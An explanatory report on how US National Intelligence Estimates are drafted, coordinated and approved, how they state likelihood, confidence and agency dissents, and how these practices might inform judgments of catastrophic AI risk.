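# National Intelligence Estimates with recorded dissents as a model for judging AI risk

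## What is a National Intelligence Estimate, and who writes it?

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint written judgment of the United States intelligence agencies on a national security question that the available evidence cannot settle. Presidents, generals and members of Congress often have to make decisions before the facts are known, such as whether to press for sanctions against a country that may or may not be building a nuclear weapon. Waiting for proof can also do harm. In an estimate, the agencies state what they think is true or likely to happen, how well founded they consider that view, and where they disagree.

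Governments now face the same kind of question about artificial intelligence. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that neither their developers nor governments can stop or correct, with no clear way to regain control. Nobody can yet show whether such harm will occur, but decisions about building and regulating these systems must be made anyway.

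The agencies behind an estimate make up the intelligence community, the 18 US government bodies that collect and analyse intelligence. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, and the Department of Energy's intelligence office. The Director of National Intelligence oversees all 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The National Intelligence Council, which is part of the Director's office, drafts and coordinates the estimates. Its National Intelligence Officers are senior specialists from universities and companies as well as the agencies, and each is responsible for a region or a subject. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 207* (2008) allows these officers to call on any agency for analysis and requires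 the agency's head to provide it.

A finished estimate can run to well over a hundred pages, so it opens with a few pages of main conclusions, called key judgments. Many readers read only these. Each key judgment normally combines a term for likelihood with a rating of confidence, and an agency that disagrees can have its dissent printed alongside.

### One estimate, from request to approval

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme is unusually easy to follow. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the key judgments in *Iran* (2007), and *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how the agencies reached them. Gregory Treverton later chaired the National Intelligence Council.

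Senior civilian and military officials and Congress can request an estimate, and the Council sometimes starts one itself. Both happened in the Iranian case. By late 2006 some of the information behind the Council's existing assessment was several years old, and the Council wanted to update it. Members of Congress, worried that the Bush administration was preparing for war, also wrote a demand for a comprehensive Iran estimate into the defence authorization act for 2007. The Council negotiated this down to a series of three narrower ones. The agencies can do only so many estimates properly, so not every proposal is accepted. Sherman Kent (1975), who directed the office that produced estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, put its capacity at about 50 a year and recalled that the chairman's main task at planning meetings was to refuse suggestions.

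A National Intelligence Officer then writes the terms of reference, a paper that sets the questions, the division of drafting work and the schedule. The agencies comment on it before drafting begins. This is meant to keep them from carefully answering the wrong question. Requesters do not always know what they want, so Kent's colleagues sometimes took draft terms back to them to clarify the request. Kent also thought the terms should ask the questions that mattered, even if no one could answer them with facts.

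The questions on Iran covered the country's intentions, the domestic and foreign pressures on its leaders, their options and their technical capability. The Council stated that it did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons, but that it did assume the leadership's goals and basic structure would stay much the same over the ten years under review. It admitted that it could not confidently predict a change.

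Even so, Treverton argues that the estimate's main fault was its scope. Policymakers wanted to know how much to worry about all of Iran's nuclear activity, including civil uranium enrichment, which would determine how soon it could have a bomb. But the opening judgment covered only a "nuclear weapons program", which a footnote defined to exclude declared civil enrichment.

One or more analysts write the first draft. Drafters and contributions from several agencies should bring in evidence that a single office would miss, and the Council criticises the draft before sending it out. This process may add little fresh thinking. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a 2004 review of the agencies' work on Iraq, by a group under Richard Kerr, which found that the drafters are usually the same analysts whose earlier papers the estimate draws on. On that account, preparing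 an estimate is mostly compiling old judgments and arguing over differences.

The agencies negotiate the text line by line, in a process called coordination. Each agency reads the draft separately, and then their representatives go through it together. These meetings can get heated. Treverton reports that at one in the 1990s, an agency's representative demanded to know whom the Council's editor represented, and the editor replied that he represented the English language. On Iran, the agencies held several rounds of meetings, each lasting several days.

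Coordination is meant to expose claims that survive inside one agency only because nobody there challenges them. Kent credited it with the "elimination of absurdities", having seen representatives' far-fetched arguments fail once people from other agencies examined the evidence. John McLaughlin, who supervised the estimates as deputy head of the CIA, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters judgments down. Other officials told the same staff that it reveals disagreements. It may well do both, depending on whether the representatives respond to a disagreement by choosing vaguer words or by recording it.

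The agencies that collected the intelligence also have to vouch for it, because good reasoning does not protect against a false report and analysts reading a summary are poorly placed to spot one. The CIA's clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on sources it has withdrawn or come to doubt. After the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the Council also began requiring the heads of the main collecting agencies to submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the critical judgments.

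In early June 2007, Thomas Fingar, the Council's chairman, received a near-final draft of the estimate that essentially repeated the agencies' 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. But a long effort to collect more intelligence had begun to produce results that year, and nobody yet knew whether they were reliable. Fingar's team stopped the process, which annoyed those waiting for the estimate. Analysts reassessed the old and new intelligence in light of each other, examined closely whether Iran had planted the new intelligence, and wrote an annex of alternative explanations. A separate standards staff then reviewed the draft, which by the end had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. The agencies now judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

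The National Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the relevant agencies and chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, gives an estimate its final approval. Representatives speak for their agencies in the earlier stages, but at the Board each agency's head must accept the text or object to it. For the 2007 estimate on Iran, the Board met on 27 November and decided that the halt in Iran's nuclear weapons program was important enough to go in the first sentence. The approved conclusions are the Director's official position, regardless of how many agency heads agree with them.

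The Board had approved the text on the understanding that it would stay secret. Within days President Bush decided to declassify the key judgments, partly because he expected them to leak, and the Director's office published them on 3 December. Public debate focused on the opening clause and ignored most of what followed, including the judgment that Iran was keeping the option of a weapon open. Treverton concludes that the analysis held up, since senior officials were still repeating its main findings in 2012, but that the Council should have foreseen how the first sentence would be read. The procedure had led the agencies to abandon a judgment they had held for two years, but it did much less to make them consider how outsiders would understand the result.

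An estimate normally takes "at least several months", according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *National Intelligence Estimates*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, summarises a 2004 Senate report that described three speeds: two or three weeks for urgent estimates, four to eight weeks for ordinary ones, and more than two months for the slowest. The pace therefore slowed after Iraq. The Council counts seventeen months for the Iran estimate, but the figure is nearer twelve if the decision to write it came in late 2006, as Treverton says. In an emergency the agencies can drop almost every step. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, when Moscow sent threatening notes to Britain and France, one of Kent's colleagues drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour, and the agency heads cleared it around midnight. Kent did not recommend the method,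 because haste left no time to identify real differences of view.

### From the Office of National Estimates to the Director

North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 surprised Washington. Later that year General Walter Bedell Smith, the new head of the CIA, set up the Office of National Estimates to anticipate such events as well as analyse them. Many of the research specialists whom other agencies sent to its early meetings thought this work was disreputable. Kent recalled that they saw estimating as idle speculation about things nobody could know.

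The office produced roughly 1,500 estimates before it was replaced in 1973 by National Intelligence Officers, each with their own portfolio. Stansfield Turner, then Director of Central Intelligence, organized these officers into the National Intelligence Council in 1979. (The Director's office has dated the Council to 1973, evidently counting from the officers.) Congress wrote the Council into law in the early 1990s. Until 2005, the Council answered to the Director of Central Intelligence, who led the whole intelligence community and also ran the CIA. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 separated the two jobs, and in 2005 the first Director of National Intelligence took over the community and the Council. The CIA's chief thus lost control of the estimates, although the Council had relied heavily on CIA analysts for research and drafting since its founding.

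In late 2026 the Council is still part of the Director's office. Jay Clayton became Director in August and wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, which relays New York Times reporting. The Council he took over had lost staff and, for a time, its principal author, the CIA. Officials told Reuters that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025 and that production slowed, in a report NDTV published as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*. The Director's office disputes the slowdown, and the CIA maintains that it "participates fully". An intelligence official says the CIA has lately resumed co-authoring some of the assessments, in another version of the report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured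 Under Trump*. Even on this more favourable account, the largest analytic agency withdrew from joint authorship for a period, and the Council could not replace it.

### Secrets and mysteries

Joseph Nye, another former chairman of the Council, and Treverton have both written about the difference between two sorts of question that reach intelligence agencies. A secret is a fact that someone knows and hides. A mystery is a matter nobody can yet know, such as a decision not yet taken. (Treverton's preferred word for a question with a findable answer is "puzzle".)

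The Iran estimate dealt with both a secret and a mystery. Whether Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 was a secret, because people in Tehran knew the answer and a spy or an intercepted message could reveal it. Whether Iran would eventually choose to build a bomb was a mystery, because its leaders might not have made up their minds and could reverse any choice they made. A single key judgment can mix the two. The agencies wrote that they could not confidently judge whether Tehran was willing to maintain the halt indefinitely, which was a mystery, or whether it had already set a deadline for restarting, which would have been a secret.

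Better intelligence collection resolves secrets, as it did in 2007 for the question of whether Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. It helps far less with mysteries, such as whether Iran's leaders would extend the halt. The agencies could only reason about what would influence that decision, and they suggested that some combination of international pressure and opportunities for security and prestige might persuade the leaders to extend it. More than four years later James Clapper, by then the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the agencies still did not know whether Iran would eventually decide to build nuclear weapons.

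The Congressional Research Service considers National Intelligence Estimates most valuable when they draw on intelligence from sensitive sources that outsiders lack. On broad subjects, such as China's development over twenty years, it doubts that they are any more accurate than the work of leading academics. Some observers add that classified estimates don't face the open criticism that scholarly work does.

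Clapper's remark came from what is now called the Annual Threat Assessment, the document people most often confuse with an estimate. The Director presents this unclassified survey of worldwide threats to Congress every year. It covers many countries and subjects, each only briefly, while an estimate examines a single question at length and its full text usually remains classified. On Iran's nuclear intentions, the 2012 survey contained little more than the statement that Iran was keeping its option open and that the agencies did not know what it would decide. The 2007 estimate's key judgments, by contrast, showed where the Department of Energy and the State Department's analysts disagreed with the other agencies.

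## How does an estimate state likelihood and confidence?

In March 1951 the agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would attack Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for intelligence officers, Kent recalled answering that he personally put the odds at around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

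The board members had worked over the text together without noticing that they disagreed. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent disagree about whether an attack is likely, and readers would have learned this from a recorded dissent. Because the phrase was vague, both could approve the text. This was the office's 29th estimate in about five months, and Kent began to wonder how many of the earlier ones hid similar disagreements.

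### From five bands to seven

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to match phrases to numerical odds. They first chose 11 phrases and gave each a figure, but dropped the scheme because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands.

| Kent's term | Probability | Give or take about |
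|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's scale is less precise than it looks. No term covers the range from 12 to 20 percent. His table puts "probably not" at 30 percent, and he treated "unlikely" as a synonym, but he explained "unlikely" to readers as a one-in-four chance.

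Kent kept the word "possible" off his scale of likelihood terms and reserved it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He forbade writers to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility". By contrast, photo interpreters called an identification "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the alternatives, which Kent would have called "probable".

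Kent never persuaded the agencies to adopt his table. He called his opponents "poets", and one of them replied that he was giving language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because such phrases let them hint at odds that the evidence could not justify stating outright. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, gives the poets some support. It found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

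Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as *Analytic Standards* (2015), now gives the agencies a compulsory scale for likelihood. Analysts must use one of its two sets of terms, and a text that mixes the sets must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
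| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Britain's equivalent, the probability yardstick, also has seven terms but leaves gaps between their ranges. For example, "highly unlikely" means roughly 10 to 20 percent, and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent.

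The American bands share their boundaries, so an event with a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The bands are also wide. "Unlikely" covers chances from one in five to nearly even, and a government might well prepare for one and not the other. Kent wrote that a 30 percent chance of something grave is highly significant, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take it as a reason to stop worrying. He advised using a few more words in such cases.

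### What readers take the words to mean

A scale only helps if readers interpret the terms as the writers do. Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues tested ordinary usage in *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986). They showed people pairs of spinners, each with a coloured area representing a probability, and asked which spinner a term such as "likely" or "doubtful" described better, and by how much. The answers let them plot how well each term fitted every probability from 0 to 100 percent. Each person's answers were fairly stable, but people differed widely from one another. The disagreement on Kent's board therefore reflected ordinary differences in usage rather than carelessness, and nothing in normal conversation makes people compare what they mean by these terms.

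Readers can misinterpret likelihood terms even when an official scale defines them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the reports of the United Nations' climate science body. Readers took "very likely", which the panel defines as above 90 percent, to mean something lower, and they took the terms for small chances to mean something higher. Their readings also varied with their opinions about climate change. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought readers closer to the official meaning and to each other. Budescu and colleagues later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and again found that adding the numbers helped.

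Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on Directive 203's own terms in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019). They asked 924 people online to read statements containing the terms and say what probability each conveyed. In the group that saw only the words, an average of 32 percent of answers matched the directive's ranges. In a second group, which saw the range in brackets after each term, 66 percent matched. Others could click to open the full table or hover over the term to see its range, but neither helped much. The participants were not officials who read estimates for a living, who may do better. Even so, the result counts against the usual remedy of printing a glossary at the front or back of the document. Some of Kent's supporters wanted his table inside the back cover of every estimate, where most readers would probably not have looked at it.

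### Confidence

A probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone who has just picked up a strange coin and someone who has tossed it a thousand times may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent. Estimates therefore rate confidence as well as likelihood. An explanatory page published with the 2007 estimate on Iran defined the three levels:

- High confidence means that the information is good, or that the question allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
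- Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but that its quality or corroboration does not justify a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

Under Directive 203, likelihood concerns the event, and confidence concerns the basis for the judgment, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' grasp of the subject. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because the combination can mislead readers. For example, "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" can sound like a prediction that no attack will come, when the writer means that an attack is likely but the evidence is poor. Senior officials complained about such sentences, and in 2013 the Director's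 office told the National Intelligence Council to separate the two statements. The 2015 directive extended the rule to every agency.

When likelihood and confidence are separate, an estimate can also state one and omit the other. The agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but they attached no likelihood term to that finding, so a reader could not tell whether they thought it was 85 or 99 percent likely.

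Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. An analyst cannot sensibly call an event almost certain and also expect new evidence to overturn that view. Suppose she puts its probability at 97 percent. If she reasons consistently, that figure must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, since otherwise she should already have changed it. She can therefore allow at most a 6 percent chance that new evidence will bring her down to 50 percent or lower.

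ODNI did not define high, moderate or low confidence in the directive, and agencies define them differently. All give most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also consider the assumptions an argument needs, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception by an adversary. The same rating may therefore mean different things at different agencies.

Confidence ratings are also hard to combine, because a rating alone does not show whether the evidence made the sender more or less concerned. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an organisation that receives two warnings of the same cyberattack, both with "middle" confidence. Together, the warnings are reassuring if both senders first feared a serious attack and then became less worried, but alarming if both first saw no threat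 and then became concerned.

### Confidence as openness to new evidence

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a statement of confidence helps a decision-maker most when it shows how far new information could shift the probability.

A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, makes the idea precise. It has two parameters, which work roughly like counts of the favourable and unfavourable cases seen so far. The estimated probability is the first count divided by the total. Take two judgments that both come to 20 percent:

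- Beta(2,8) gives 2/10, or 20 percent. One more favourable observation makes it 3/11, or about 27 percent.
- Beta(20,80) gives 20/100, also 20 percent. One more favourable observation makes it 21/101, or about 21 percent.

Suppose a government would order an expensive precaution if the probability reached 25 percent. Under the first judgment, a single report could change the decision, so it may be worth waiting a month for more intelligence, whereas under the second it would take seven favourable reports in a row. If the estimate gave only the figure of 20 percent, the people deciding whether to act or wait would not see this difference.

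Low confidence is not a reason to expect the figure to rise. An unfavourable observation would lower the first judgment only to about 18 percent, but on that judgment it is four times as likely as a favourable one. This offsets the larger rise that a favourable observation would bring, so the best estimate for now is still 20 percent.

The arithmetic suits repeated events of the same kind, which most intelligence questions do not involve. Analysts would have to name the evidence that might arrive, say when, and judge how much it would change their estimate. With a mystery, such as what an undecided foreign leader will do, there may also be no evidence to collect, so the probability will hardly change even if its basis is weak. If confidence meant only resistance to new evidence, this guess would earn a high rating. Friedman and Zeckhauser addressed the problem in *Analytic Confidence and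 Political Decision-Making* (2018) by splitting confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the judgment to new information. In their survey experiments, national security professionals took each of these into account separately when they evaluated decisions. A single rating such as "moderate" cannot convey all three.

The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why the distinction between likelihood and confidence matters. In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where analysts suspected bin Laden was living. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that analysts and officials gave probabilities from a low of 30 or 40 percent to a high of 95 percent. Michael Morell, the deputy director of the CIA, put it at 60 percent. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012),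 Morell told the president that everyone was working from the same information. Officials who had spent years successfully tracking al-Qaeda were more certain than those who had lived through the failure over Iraq's weapons.

Obama found the discussion confusing. He told the meeting that the odds were 50–50, and later complained that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to one. If the president gives equal weight to an adviser who says 40 percent and one who says 80, his probability is 60 percent, and the spread adds nothing to a decision he must make that day. This is true, but the weights are hard to choose, and it helps to know why the advisers disagree. Estimates that differ because of the advisers' temperaments should probably be averaged, but advisers who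 hold different pieces of evidence should exchange them first.

Obama could not decide whether to wait based on the spread in his advisers' estimates. He needed to know whether another month of surveillance was likely to settle who lived in the compound, and how likely the secret was to leak in the meantime. Bin Laden was there, but one outcome does little to show that the adviser who said 95 percent had judged the evidence better than the adviser who said 60 percent.

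### Words or numbers?

Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel argue in *Words or Numbers?* (2021), a review of the psychological research, that if the directive already defines its words as percentages, analysts could simply write the percentages. They accept that people find numbers harder to produce and that readers with weak numeracy may misunderstand them. But training can reduce those problems, whereas words are inherently vague. Numbers also allow finer distinctions, and results from forecasting tournaments suggest that rounding good forecasters' figures into seven bands makes them somewhat less accurate.

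Analysts have resisted numerical probabilities for decades. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main series, with letters to show confidence in the sources, but later stopped. John McLaughlin promoted numerical probabilities at the CIA in the 1990s with no more success. The usual complaint is that the numbers give false precision. One policy expert told Kantor and colleagues that most confidence ratings have this problem when they rest on a single analyst's opinion.

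The objection that numbers are too exact is a weak argument for using words instead. A directive from the Director of National Intelligence defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent, so an analyst who uses the word must be able to defend that range. If 30 percent is too exact, the analyst can write "between 20 and 40 percent".

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information, contrary to critics' fear that numbers would make decision-makers reckless. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters. That is an argument for training analysts and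 scoring their forecasts.

People also repeat numbers without their caveats. Officials once obliged Kent's office to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. His colleagues feared that somebody would separate the tables from their warnings, so they printed another warning across the tables in red. According to Kent, when estimators said a question was impossible to answer, officials pressed them for a figure by asking what they were paid for or threatening to go to someone who knew less. Anyone asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe can expect similar pressure.

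Kent's unmodified "possible" let analysts tell the reader to prepare for something without pretending to know the odds. The explanatory page in the Iran estimate similarly provided for words such as "might" and "may" where the information was too sketchy to assess likelihood. Every term on Directive 203's scale carries a percentage, so the scale has no term for such cases. The loss is real but limited, because whoever decides whether to prepare must still act as if the chance were large enough or not, and will usually be worse placed to judge it than the analysts.

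On this evidence, an estimate should ideally give the likelihood term, the percentage range directly after it, and a sentence on what could change the judgment. The directive requires the term and does not forbid the percentages.

### Chances below 1 percent

The American scale goes no lower than 1 percent. This hardly matters for most intelligence questions, because few decisions about sanctions or troop movements depend on the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent. For rare catastrophes, it can matter more than anything else in the estimate. If an event would kill a billion people, the expected loss is ten million lives at a probability of 1 percent and 100,000 at 0.01 percent. An analyst who means 0.01 percent has no suitable term. If she writes "remote", a reader who consults the table will think the chance is at least a hundred times greater than she meant.

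The right term also depends on the period the estimate covers. A danger with a 0.5 percent chance of occurring each year falls below the scale. Over 50 years, the probability rises to about 22 percent, which the directive calls "unlikely", if the annual chance stays the same and each year is independent. Readers would learn very little from an estimate of catastrophic AI risk that used one of these terms without stating the period.

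On the climate panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" means any chance under 1 percent, so it covers both one in 200 and one in a million. Adding more terms would not help much, but numbers can express the difference. It is hard to check whether an analyst who says 0.1 percent should have said 0.01 percent, because an event with either probability will almost never occur. Analysts would therefore need to show how they reached such a figure, for example by multiplying the chances of the separate steps that must all happen.

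### The 2026 bill to put the standards into law

Directive 203 is an order of the Director of National Intelligence, so a later Director can rewrite it. Section 603 of a Senate Intelligence Committee bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026), would make most of the directive's standards law. Analysts who draw on several types of intelligence would have to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for the judgment, explain the causes of uncertainty, and use one of the directive's sets of terms. Most reports would also need a section explaining how the analysts had applied the main standards, with exceptions for the President's Daily Brief and anything under 300 words. Agency heads would have to develop measures of how well their analysts comply.

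The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes section 603 as codifying the directive, but the bill omits the directive's ban on combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence. The bill lets agency heads add to the standards, so they could keep that rule, but a future Director could drop it without asking Congress. The bill also does not define the three confidence levels. It refers to the directive's likelihood terms without listing them, which may leave the Director free to revise the bands or add one below 1 percent.

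The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3, according to its press release (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still listed the committee's written report of 5 August as the latest action. The House intelligence committee has approved its own version (ExecutiveGov, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*), so the two chambers would have to agree on a text.

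The previous year's intelligence act passed as part of the annual defence bill, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). Section 603 could pass the same way, but by mid-November 2026 Congress had not finished this year's defence bill either. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls that bill's future uncertain, with little time left before control of both chambers changes hands.

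## How is a dissent recorded, and what does it tell the reader?

The likelihood term in a key judgment gives the view of only the agencies that accept it. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies judged that the country would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented in brackets directly after that judgment, putting the date no earlier than 2013 because it foresaw technical and management problems. An official could see from that one sentence which agency disagreed, about what, and why.

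### Who may dissent, and when

Only agencies can dissent, so an analyst who disagrees with a draft must persuade her superiors. If they overrule her, readers of the estimate won't learn of her view. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, has proposed a separate channel for individual analysts to send policymakers a reasoned dissent.

An agency usually dissents in two steps. At the coordination meetings, its representative argues against the disputed passage and, if that fails, enters a reservation. At the final Board meeting, the agency's head decides whether to turn the reservation into a formal dissent, drop it or accept a compromise. Sherman Kent recalled that he could usually tell how many dissents were coming from the pile of papers staff laid out on the table beforehand.

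The main text is the Director's view, and the other agencies cannot outvote him, so a reader cannot assume that it is what most agencies think. In the early 1950s, several agencies' representatives sometimes claimed that they were the majority and that the Director's position should go in the footnote. Kent's board always refused. General Smith once said he would publish an estimate from which every other agency dissented, if he had to. In February 1956 his successor, Allen Dulles, came close to doing so. Dulles thought there was an even chance that the United States could send Israel a moderate quantity of defensive arms without the worst Arab reactions, and none of the agency heads agreed. He put their view in one paragraph, as that of the majority, and his own in the next.

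When the Director also ran the CIA, the agency had no dissent of its own because the estimate was the Director's paper. Kent thought it absurd for the Director's deputy to dissent from that paper, but in early 1974 a deputy did. Different people now hold the two jobs, so the CIA can disagree with the Director like any other agency.

Kent thought the Director's authority had to be paired with a right to dissent. Agencies obliged to agree would have negotiated every controversial estimate down to platitudes, and they would have rebelled if the Director had forced his text on them. A printed dissent also gave an agency's head less excuse for taking his case privately to the president. When an Air Force general interrupted a briefing to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with a finding on Soviet forces, Eisenhower asked whether the estimate had a footnote saying so. It did not, and Dulles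 had never heard of the objection. Eisenhower had Dulles withdraw the estimate and take it back to the agencies. Only the head of Air Force intelligence supported the general's view, which was then recorded in a footnote.

### From footnotes to the main text

In the intelligence agencies' jargon, "footnote" mainly meant a member's major disagreement with an otherwise agreed estimate, as Alexander (2007) complained in *An Intelligence Role for the Footnote*. Scholars use footnotes to identify their sources.

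A dissenter wrote his own footnote. A 1947 directive had required the agencies to agree on the statement of a dissent, but later versions dropped the requirement, and one Director remarked that a dissenter could print the Lord's Prayer if he liked. Kent somewhat regretted this freedom because he thought a dissent should define the disagreement as precisely as possible. By custom, dissenters could not boast that events had proved an earlier footnote right, or question the sanity or morals of those who supported the text. When one dissenter wanted his footnote of several hundred words repeated beside the conclusions, where busy readers would see it, the chairman made him use a shorter version there that referred readers to the full footnote inside.

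Until 1965 a footnote gave only the dissenter's title. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was annoyed by several dissents from the military services in his own department and asked who the "nameless dissenter" was. From then on, estimates named the officials who concurred and those who dissented.

In the 1970s, disagreements began to move into the main text. The Nixon White House had pressed for changes in how the estimates of Soviet strategic forces presented dissent, and in June 1973 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, asked the incoming Director, William Colby, to spare him "any consensus language". Marchio describes the exchange in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*. Later in the decade, the CIA and the Air Force disagreed by at least 1,000 miles about the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber. Each had hired contractors to investigate and had decent evidence.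 Stansfield Turner, the Director, put both opinions in the estimate.

Moving dissents from footnotes into the text made them harder to overlook, but it also gave the Director more control. Turner discouraged footnotes and often decided himself, before the Board met, which views deserved inclusion as alternatives. In another dispute, over how Soviet leaders would interpret American behaviour in a conflict, he adopted the CIA's position and changed the wording only slightly.

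The law still allows this discretion. A 1964 directive required an estimate to have the Board members' concurrence or carry "a statement of any substantive differing opinion". The National Security Act, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, requires the National Intelligence Council to include alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". In practice, these views may appear in the text or as footnotes.

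### Why one small bureau dissents so often

The Bureau of Intelligence and Research has roughly 300 staff and no spies. Carlin (2005), a former head of its Northeast Asia division, wrote in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* that the bureau probably takes more dissenting footnotes for its size than any other intelligence agency in the world. Its best-known footnotes are on Iraq's weapons.

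Part of the explanation is that the bureau has its own analysts and some of its own evidence. It reads the embassies' reports closely and commissions opinion surveys abroad, which in 2022 led it to expect stronger Ukrainian resistance to Russia than the other agencies did. It also has a different main reader, the Secretary of State, whose department buys no missiles or bombers, so its budget doesn't depend on the size of a foreign threat.

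This independence mattered in 1969. In its draft of that year's estimate on Soviet strategic forces, the CIA wrote that the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to try to acquire the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. Shortly before the Board met, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense asked Richard Helms, the Director, to revise the passage because it contradicted what the Secretary was telling the public. Helms deleted the whole paragraph. The State Department's representative put it back as a footnote, which he could do because he did not answer to the Secretary of Defense.

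But the bureau also had a department's policies to defend. Serving a different customer makes an agency more likely to disagree with the others, but not more likely to be right. In Kent's time the bureau had to clear draft estimates with the State Department's policy desks, and its representatives sometimes argued in meetings for whatever the department was promoting. In 1962 its chief, Roger Hilsman, heard President Kennedy talk about Laos and thought a draft estimate had become irrelevant and perhaps offensive to the president. Hilsman demanded its withdrawal, threatened to get a presidential order, and eventually dissented from the entire estimate in almost 1,000 words.

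### What a named dissent tells the reader

Suppose that two agencies disagree about whether a foreign government will test a nuclear weapon within a year. The first considers it very likely and the second unlikely. After a long afternoon their representatives settle on this sentence:

> Continuing activity at the test site could support a nuclear test, which the government may choose to conduct if circumstances change.

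Both can sign it, because it will be true whatever happens. An official who has to decide whether to send an envoy or prepare sanctions learns nothing from it. Had the second agency dissented, the estimate might have read:

> We judge that a nuclear test within a year is very likely, because the tunnelling at the site matches the work done before the last test. The Bureau of Foreign Analysis judges a test unlikely. It believes the tunnelling is meant to repair flood damage, and that the government will not risk the foreign loan it expects in the spring.

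Now the official knows that the two agencies have seen the same tunnelling and explain it differently. She can ask for pictures of the site from before the flood. She also knows that the bureau's view depends partly on the loan and should be reconsidered if the loan falls through.

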